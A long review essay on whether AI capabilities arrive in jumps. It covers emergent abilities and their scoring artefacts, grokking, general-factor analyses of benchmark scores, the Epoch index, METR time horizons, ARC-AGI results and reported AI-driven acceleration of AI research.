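*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known claims of sudden gains in AI. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. For example, small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored near zero on a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but the score rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

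Another of their examples shows that a flat score can wrongly suggest a missing mechanism when a larger model would be enough. In one test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its makers suggested that its design or training method might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat guessing without such a redesign.

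Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers' scoring methods had created many of these jumps. The table illustrates this for a sum with a five-digit answer, assuming that the model's chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
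|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 1% |
| 60% | 3 | 8% |
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 77% |

If a model steadily gets more digits right in arithmetic but only perfect answers count, its score stays near zero and then rises quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, the jump disappeared. Multiple-choice tests can have the same effect. On a question with two options, a model's mark goes from 0 to 1 when the probability it gives the right option rises from 49% to 51%.

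Small tests and large gaps in size between models also make steady gains look sudden. A model that gets 1% of sums right will score zero on a test of 50 sums about 60% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues had only four sizes of GPT-3 to compare, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so they could not see any gradual improvement between the two.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities on an earlier list of those found in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, one for exact answers and one for multiple choice. The paper also produces an apparent emergent ability in networks that classify images, by counting a success only when the network gets every image in a set right.

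*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems in Korean. Scores stayed near zero until models reached a certain amount of training, then rose sharply. But the results of weaker models predicted how well stronger ones would do at every step except the last. In one set of problems that last step was a simple division, so errors had probably accumulated over the earlier steps.

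Schaeffer and colleagues' argument shows that a jump in a score is weak evidence of a jump in the model's ability, but they don't claim that all emergent abilities are illusions.

### What survives the objection

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models' skills with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored two of these four tests with continuous measures and found the same pattern.

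A loss of 2.2 means that the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 11%, as a geometric average. At a loss of 2.0 the probability is about 14%, so a small gain in prediction can separate a model with no measurable skill from one with some. Scores climbed gradually as loss fell below 2.2, so Du and colleagues had found a point where progress starts rather than a sudden jump. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) likewise found that certain sequence-recall skills appeared at about the same loss in models of different sizes.

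Training loss doesn't always predict task performance well. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. Some of the other 28 showed jumps, while on others scores were erratic or got worse as loss fell. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from this and other work that better scoring removes some but not all of the irregularity.

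The strongest evidence of real jumps comes from training the same model many times. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting values and the order of their training examples. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The clusters also appeared under a continuous score, so they were not created by the choice of scoring method.

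As the networks got larger, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually. Someone who trained only one network of each size might see a failure followed by a success, and mistake luck for a threshold. Networks with a single layer never succeeded, however wide they were, so there was also a real minimum, but it was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar jumps within single training runs. They studied ten language models at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a series of numbers that had already appeared once. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. In one run, the probability the model gave to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between two saved versions separated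 by little training.

The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention, the part of the network that selects which earlier words to use. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version from before the leap, that version gained most of the improvement. This is good evidence of an abrupt change inside the model. But the models all had fewer than a billion parameters and the skills were elementary, so larger models may acquire harder skills differently.

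A model's training loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns thousands of small skills suddenly, as long as it learns them at different times. Similarly, a class average can rise gradually when each child improves overnight, but on different nights. Smooth overall progress is therefore compatible with sudden changes in particular skills.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, continues to fail on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly masters those too. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this in *Grokking* (2022), using small networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. One network was almost perfect on its training examples within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million steps to do as well on new ones.

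*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside such a network during the delay. The network in the study learned to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, from 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Once trained, it turns each number into angles on a circle, adds the angles, and converts the result back into a number. Removing this mechanism reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing nearly everything else slightly improved it.

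Once they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with the mechanism alone, and how badly it did without it. Training turned out to have three phases:

1. The network memorises the training examples.
2. The general mechanism grows, while results on new sums remain poor.
3. The memorised answers fade, and results on new sums shoot up.

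The jump therefore came after the mechanism had formed. Training included weight decay, a constant pressure towards weaker connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as a competition that the general mechanism wins under this pressure because it is more efficient than a store of separate answers. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the network that took nearly a million steps was trained without it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) shows mathematically that remnants of memorisation can delay success even when a network has almost learned the right pattern.

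Grokking partly supports both sides of the argument about thresholds. Ruthenis, who expects AGI to arrive with little outward warning, is right that a mechanism can exist before it affects results. Nanda and colleagues also had to understand the finished mechanism before they could trace its growth, and nobody could do that for a mechanism that doesn't exist yet. But the mechanism they studied formed gradually and could do only one kind of sum. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that grokking in large language models happens at different times for different groups of training data, which doesn't look like a single leap to general understanding.

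### Three kinds of jump

A sudden rise on a graph may be a jump in the score, in a real skill or in general ability.

If the score has jumped but the underlying ability has not, a finer measure of the same answers will show steady progress, as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends trying a continuous score and separating easy questions from hard ones before calling an ability emergent.

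A jump in a real skill still appears when performance is scored continuously, and researchers may be able to find a change inside the model that causes it. Both were true of the sudden learning in Baherwani and colleagues' models, but each jump was in a narrow skill, such as continuing a repeated series.

A jump in general ability would improve many unrelated skills at about the same time, including skills the AI had never practised. The starting point of 2.2 shared by four tests in Du and colleagues' results looks a little like this. But two of those tests were sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese, and the other two were the same set of mathematics problems in each language. The other eight tests showed no such starting point.

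Even a rise across many subjects can come from one narrow skill. The popular MMLU test has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Zhao and colleagues partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture that included such questions. With certain mixtures, some copies scored near zero, mainly because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. A copy that learned the format would improve in law, history and physics at once without learning anything about them.

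Emergent abilities are therefore much better evidence for jumps in particular skills than for a jump in general ability. A sceptic about a general-intelligence threshold reached a similar view in *emergent abilities of large language models linkpost*, accepting Wei and colleagues' work as strong evidence of surprising jumps but not as settling the debate.

### Why a practical jump matters anyway

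People who use an AI often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one of its five digits wrong fails, even though 80% of the digits are correct. All-or-nothing scoring may therefore be a poor measure of how a model is changing but a good measure of when it becomes useful.

Suppose a company earns £10 for each 20-step job its AI completes, and pays £10 to fix each job the AI gets wrong. If the AI gets 96% of steps right, it completes 44% of the jobs, and the company loses about £1.16 per job. At 97%, it completes 54%, and the company makes about 88p per job. A gain of one percentage point could lead the company to give the AI all such work at once.

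The same arithmetic applies to harmful tasks. If a cyberattack requires 20 steps to all go right, an AI with a 90% chance of success on each step will usually fail, and one with a 99% chance will usually succeed. A successful attack does the same harm whether the AI's success rate on each step rose gradually or suddenly.

The cause of a jump affects how much warning people get. If steady gains on each step of a task produce the jump, testers can anticipate it by measuring the steps separately. If a skill appears abruptly and at random, they may have to train several copies of a model to estimate how likely the next one is to have it.

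## Does one general factor describe AI systems?

A jump in general ability would raise many unrelated skills at once, so it matters whether the skills of AI systems rise and fall together. Researchers check this much as Spearman did with schoolchildren, using AI models in place of pupils and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) in place of school subjects. They can then extract a general factor from the table of scores.

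Many of these studies use principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Its first component is the weighted average of the tests that captures the most variation between models. Factor analysis counts only the variation that the tests share, so percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of *K* tests correlates at *r*, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. When *r* is 0.5, that is 60% for five tests and 51% for forty. When *r* is 0, it is still 20% for five tests.

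### Early results

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard. One factor accounted for 85% of the differences in their scores on 22 tests, about twice the share a general factor usually explains in people. But Ilić did not remove near-copies of the same model, and 19 of the 22 tests were subjects from a single exam, MMLU.

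A later version of the study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), began with 3,862 models and kept only the 591 that were distinct enough. The general factor's share was 66%. The tests and the statistical model had also changed, so the near-copies may not explain the whole difference. Tests correlated at 0.73 on average, against 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One likely reason is that models don't get tired, so they can answer hundreds of questions per test, which leaves less to chance. Ilić and Gignac also tried and failed to fit four broad abilities from the CHC model.

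In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the differences between models), predicting text (31%) and reasoning (17%). The result conflicts with Ilić's less than it seems to, because the three factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a general factor could sit above them, as *g* does in the CHC model. With so few models, the statistical fit was also poor.

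In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied 77 models from 21 families. Models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in their benchmark scores, and the first three for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose by about the same amount each time training compute doubled.

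### *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*

Krakauer (2026) asked in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* whether the general factor has changed over time. His data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Companies seldom report every benchmark, so 58% of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five main tests: MMLU, school mathematics, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science.

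Krakauer calls the first component *G*. It accounted for 90% of the differences among the 19 models. Much of this was because newer models were better at everything. When Krakauer subtracted the score he would expect from a model's release date alone, *G*'s share fell to 77%.

He then split the models into four periods and recalculated *G* in each, leaving out the science test to include 22 models.

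| Period | Models | Average correlation between tests | *G*'s share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that *G* peaked while every company improved its models in the same way, by making them larger and using more data, then fell as companies began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before they answer. He infers that AI is heading towards a "society of minds", a collection of specialised abilities, rather than AGI. He would rather researchers measured how many dimensions intelligence has.

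The evidence for the fall is weak. The 64% figure comes from four models, too few for a statistical test, as Krakauer accepts. He tested the previous period by shuffling the scores to destroy any real correlations. With seven models and four tests, the shuffled scores gave a share of 64% or more one time in twenty. With only four models, shuffled scores would reach 64% more often, so we can infer almost nothing about the strength of *G* from the last row of the table.

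The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on more models but also has ordinary explanations. Krakauer argues that progress over time can't have inflated *G* much within a six-month period, but the period with the highest figure lasted 13 months. The tests also became easier for the models, whose average scores on the five main tests rose from 59% to 80% between those two periods. Scores on easy tests correlate less, as Fogarty and Stankov argued about able people. When Krakauer instead added the models one by one in order of release, *G*'s share of the four-test scores stayed above 90%. He thinks the early models in this growing pool hide the later decline. No second component passed his shuffling test in any period with enough models to check.

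Krakauer also removed *G* from the scores. In what remained, competition mathematics correlated positively with science, and school mathematics with programming, but school mathematics and science correlated at −0.80. The negative correlations are mostly a result of arithmetic, though Krakauer takes them as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. *G* is close to a plain average of the five tests, so removing it leaves roughly how far each score lies above or below the model's own average. Those five differences must add up to about zero, which forces their average correlation to be around −0.25 even if no skill harms another. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positive pairings may still be real, though they rest on 19 models.

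In his view, the most important result is that *G* changed direction, meaning that the weights of the five tests shifted. The largest shift, 6.4 degrees, came when he added a single model, DeepSeek V3. The old and new weights are still nearly identical at 6.4 degrees, since the shift would have to reach 90 degrees for them to have nothing in common.

### What remains after the general dimension

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a wider range of tests, including video questions, a factory-building game and office work on a computer. It found that the first component captured only about half the differences in scores. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored higher on the second component if they did well on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, and lower if they did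 well on vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025.

Later studies also found one large dimension and at most a few small ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70% and finds up to three components larger than chance would produce.

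The small dimensions can still be useful. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The usual statistical rules pointed to a single factor. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the rest. Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one, at least with the simple linear methods that worked best. A single number is therefore a good summary of a model, but it omits some information that helps predict the model's scores.

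### What can inflate the factor

A sample of models that differ greatly in age or size will show a general factor even if their skills are otherwise unrelated. Suppose that old models average 30% in both history and coding, and new ones average 70% in both. Within each generation, the two skills are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Pooling the two generations in equal numbers produces a correlation of 0.8. Epoch AI gives the same warning about benchmarks with scores from many different years. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor, and controlling for it cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%.

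Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation in scores. When Kearns added model size and let scores follow an S-shaped curve, the analysis instead gave three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size. But an analysis with the curve and without size gave almost the same three factors, so the curve seems to be what split the general factor. The three factors also began to rise at different model sizes, with simple counting and parsing first and tasks that require keeping track of several steps last.

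Correcting for size and date can also remove too much. If larger and newer models really are better at nearly everything, the correction removes some of the general ability researchers want to measure. Zhu accepts that the part of the factor linked to date contains real progress.

Related models cause a different problem. If a leaderboard had 100 slightly altered copies of a weak model and 100 of a strong one, almost every test would correlate with every other, yet the 200 entries would contain little more information than two. Of Burnell and colleagues' 29 models, 17 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of how mathematical skill carries over between languages, includes model family in its statistical analysis so that a family with many versions doesn't count as many independent cases.

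Overlapping benchmarks also strengthen the general factor. Ilić and Gignac's battery had no test of spatial ability but had separate tests of European and American history, which correlated at 0.97. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because Epoch AI studied 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.79 within categories.

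Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at. If every company works each year on mathematics, coding and science, all three scores will rise together, whether or not progress in one helps the others.

These problems arise because AI models aren't a population in the way that people are. Researchers can draw a random sample of Italian adults, but it is unclear what a random AI model would be. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and that the set of models changes much faster than human abilities do. A general factor of 85% or 66% therefore describes only one table of scores, and a different choice of models could change the percentage.

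### Could the factor reveal a mechanism?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce a strong general dimension. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. In the same way, a large supermarket sells more bread and more socks than a small one, though selling bread doesn't help it sell socks. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

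Even in the deep world, the underlying ability could come in degrees. As with people, a general mechanism that every model had would not appear in the factor. If only some models had it, they would score higher on every test and *G* would be strong. Once all new models had it, *G* could weaken again. A threshold at which models gain the mechanism could therefore produce the rise and fall in *G* that Krakauer describes, but so could a period of uniform growth followed by specialisation.

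*G* can also weaken without AI becoming less broadly competent. On Krakauer's five main tests, *G*'s share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, while average scores rose by 21 percentage points.

Predictions from weak models to strong ones are better evidence about a threshold. If strong models had a mechanism that weak ones lacked, a formula fitted to the weak ones should fail to predict the strong ones. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also fitted smooth curves to small models, and several supposedly emergent skills followed those curves in larger models. This counts against a new general mechanism appearing between those models, though one could still have appeared later.

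Training experiments could test more directly whether a common ability underlies the general factor. Researchers could train copies of a model on one skill each, then test every copy on skills that none had practised. If all the copies improved on those skills, that would suggest a common ability. If smaller models showed no such gains, and the gains then appeared in every field at about the same model size, that would be evidence of a threshold.

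## Has AI progress come in jumps?

If AI systems had suddenly gained a general mechanism, measures of their ability should show a jump. Years before today's models existed, AI safety researchers were already arguing about whether to expect such a jump. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from weak to superhuman very quickly, because he thought the gap in intelligence between the "village idiot" and Einstein was tiny.

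Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expected steadier progress. In a 2018 essay he reasoned that many people would be trying to build useful AI, so a slightly worse version of any powerful system would probably come first. He still expected rapid change, and predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years.

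### How rare are large jumps?

AI Impacts searched the history of other technologies for single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress, and found that they seem to be rare. It had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished looking. Five cases also don't give a precise rate, because the rate depends on how many trends were searched.

AI Impacts then asks whether AGI might be an exception. One argument is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring a huge gain at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. Another argument is that a company could copy its first AGI thousands of times at little cost. AI Impacts thinks those copies would only replace copies of a slightly worse system, so copying could enlarge a jump but not cause one.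 That reply works only if a slightly worse system already exists, which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about.

### How long did AI take to cross the human range?

Games and image recognition offer more direct evidence, because people's skill at them varies widely and AI has passed through much of that range. The table gives the times AI Impacts (2020) reports.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
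|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet (sorting photographs into categories) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, estimated that AI took about four decades to cross the range of human ability in chess and about two in backgammon. She inferred that general AI would also take some time to get from the level of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher.

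These figures depend heavily on the choice of start and end points. A chess program that gained 50 rating points a year would take 40 years to go from a beginner's 800 points to a world champion's 2,800. It would take 16 years if the count started with a strong club player at 2,000, and only six if it started with a grandmaster at 2,500. The figure for ImageNet starts with people who already see well and lack only practice with the categories, so it covers a much narrower range than the figures for games.

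Yudkowsky was also comparing how intelligent two minds are, not how much they had practiced. A chess beginner may be as clever as the champion but never have played. A reader of Grace's post made this objection and suggested measuring how quickly AI crosses the range of skill among people with the same training. Without such a measurement, the decades AI spent on chess are weak evidence about general intelligence. They do show that an AI can reach a beginner's level in a skill and stay below the experts for a long time.

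Grace herself gave a reason why general AI might move faster. Doubling a chess program's hardware added only 30 to 60 rating points, but she very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300. At those rates, closing a 2,000-point gap would take 33 to 67 doublings of hardware but only about seven doublings of brain size. Her estimate extrapolates from small differences between people's brains to a doubling, so it shows only that closing the gap faster is possible.

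### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI drew separate straight lines through two groups of record-setting models: those that answer directly, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that answer directly.

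OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. On that day the new trend line was at 137.3 and the old one at about 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points that would have taken about nine months to close at the old rate. The step between successive record-holders, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to OpenAI's o1-mini, was 6.6 points, or about a year of earlier progress. Both figures are far below ten years.

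Most of the gain over the old trend has come from the faster pace, and only about a quarter from the initial step. By 9 June 2026 the new line had reached 162, while the old one, if extended, would have reached about 144. The difference equals nearly three years of progress at the old rate.

Progress may have accelerated smoothly, without a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, two separate lines did best overall, with a one-off jump between them and the second rising two to three times faster. But on any one of those measures, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration on the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

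The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. A new general mechanism should have helped with WeirdML too. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

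The index may also miss an earlier jump. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and no model beat it for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record run. A version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 scored only 113. But Epoch AI starts its first trend line at GPT-4, so the line can't show whether GPT-4 was far above the earlier trend.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It has an AI attempt each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time people needed. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

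A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 196 days since the record began in 2019, but every 131 days since 2023, which is about 1.5 times as fast. *METR Time Horizons* looks only at models from 2024 and 2025 and finds a doubling about every three and a half months, though it warns that this could reflect METR's choice of coding tasks. These figures all describe a change in the pace of progress rather than a single jump.

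METR's measurements are too rough to reveal a small jump. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The top of that interval is nearly four times the bottom, a difference equal to more than eight months of progress at the recent pace.

A ten-year jump would be unmistakable, because at the overall pace it would turn a horizon of one hour into one of about 46 years. A much smaller jump can still matter a great deal, since one year of progress at that pace makes the horizon about 3.6 times as long.

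METR's figures are of little use for judging the newest models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too easy for models that reach that level, and according to Metavert, the latest update listed as of early October 2026 was from May.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The strongest candidate for a jump comes from the ARC-AGI tests. The computer scientist François Chollet devised them to measure how efficiently an AI adapts to something new, with as little help as possible from language or factual knowledge. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets an unfamiliar game with no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

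To score well on ARC-AGI-3, an AI must finish the games in about as few moves as people need. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, set that standard by having about 500 members of the public play and taking the median number of moves among those who completed each level (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

Chollet (2026) reports that people could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the verified record rose from 0.51% that month to 7.78% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol held it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. With software that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize called this "a noticeable step-function change".

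The size of that step depends almost entirely on how one extends the earlier trend. The table shows how long the rise from 7.78% to 62.7% would have taken at the March-to-July pace.

| Assumed trend | Time for the same rise |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.2 years |
| S-shaped curve | Just under 4 months |
| Steady doubling | Just under 3 months |

GPT-6 Astra came about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, so on the second and third assumptions it was only slightly early. Two earlier scores are too few to tell which trend is right. An S-shaped curve is a natural choice for a percentage, since scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, but it may still be wrong.

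Part of the rise came from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happened. Its score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with no change to the model. They reran the games it did badly on at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, and ARC Prize did not verify the result. The result still suggests that much of the necessary ability existed by July.

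The measured size of an advance also depends on how much reasoning the model does. On ARC Prize's standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting and 17.5% at its low setting. Testing only the low setting would have shown a much smaller advance.

A jump in general ability should have raised scores on other tests as well. But the software company MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, another combined measure. Astra's coding scores were roughly level with rival models' scores. ARC Prize also noticed an all-or-nothing pattern within individual games, where an AI that has grasped the rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person. These jumps happen one game at a time, just as smaller language models make sudden gains in particular skills.

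Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, have also risen steeply. The winning entry in the annual contest scored 24.0% in 2025, according to ARC Prize's results, and 91.25% a year later, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also mentions a tiny model, with 76 million parameters and no prior training on other data, that scored 36% on the public leaderboard. Nobody would call that model generally intelligent, so narrow skill must be enough to solve a good part of the test.

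### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Ruthenis claimed in 2023 that language models could not create new methods. If that was right, they should not have created any since. Open problems test this prediction better than benchmarks do, because benchmark problems have already been solved and a model may have memorised the solutions.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

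Alpöge guided the approach at first, so some of the original ideas may have been his, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The result is still strong evidence against the prediction that language models would contribute nothing original, because mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years with much the same published mathematics.

The view that ability comes in degrees can easily account for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Models had been solving harder and harder problems. By July, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known open problem about networks. Because an incomplete proof doesn't settle a conjecture, steady gains in ability would still produce a sudden success. AI Impacts doesn't count such firsts, where a total goes from zero to one, as discontinuities.

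Ruthenis could explain it in two ways. One is that Claude combined existing methods on a vast scale. He had conceded that a large enough stock of methods might make this possible. Faisal reports that ARC Prize makes a similar distinction. It believes AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and its next test will look for genuinely new ideas. But if combining existing methods can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a lack of new ones limits AI much less than Ruthenis expected.

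The other explanation is that a general mechanism formed in the models after 2023. If so, abilities in many fields should have jumped together. The Epoch index shows at most a jump equal to about a year of progress, in September 2024, and no clear jump between then and summer 2026. Its data end before November 2026, so they can't rule out a later jump in the model that found the proof.

Deutsch also wanted an AI to explain why it had chosen its problem. The Riemann hypothesis was already the most famous problem in mathematics, so solving it shows very little about whether an AI can find its own problems.

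### Fast growth without a jump

AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation inside Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

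Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

Estimates of the rate of AI progress can depend heavily on the end date. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose at about 18 points a year between October 2025 and June 2026, up from about 13 over the previous thirteen months. But no model had beaten the June record by 1 September, and extending the period to that date lowers the rate to about 13.5 points a year.

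If AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers must be getting more than twice as much done, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and researchers must get four to nine times as much done. She raises her guess to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence.

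Growth of this kind could become extreme without a discontinuity. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every year and a company finishes a new model every month.

| Year | Progress, in years at the original pace | Average gain per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 month |
| 2 | 2 | 2 months |
| 3 | 4 | 4 months |
| 4 | 8 | 8 months |

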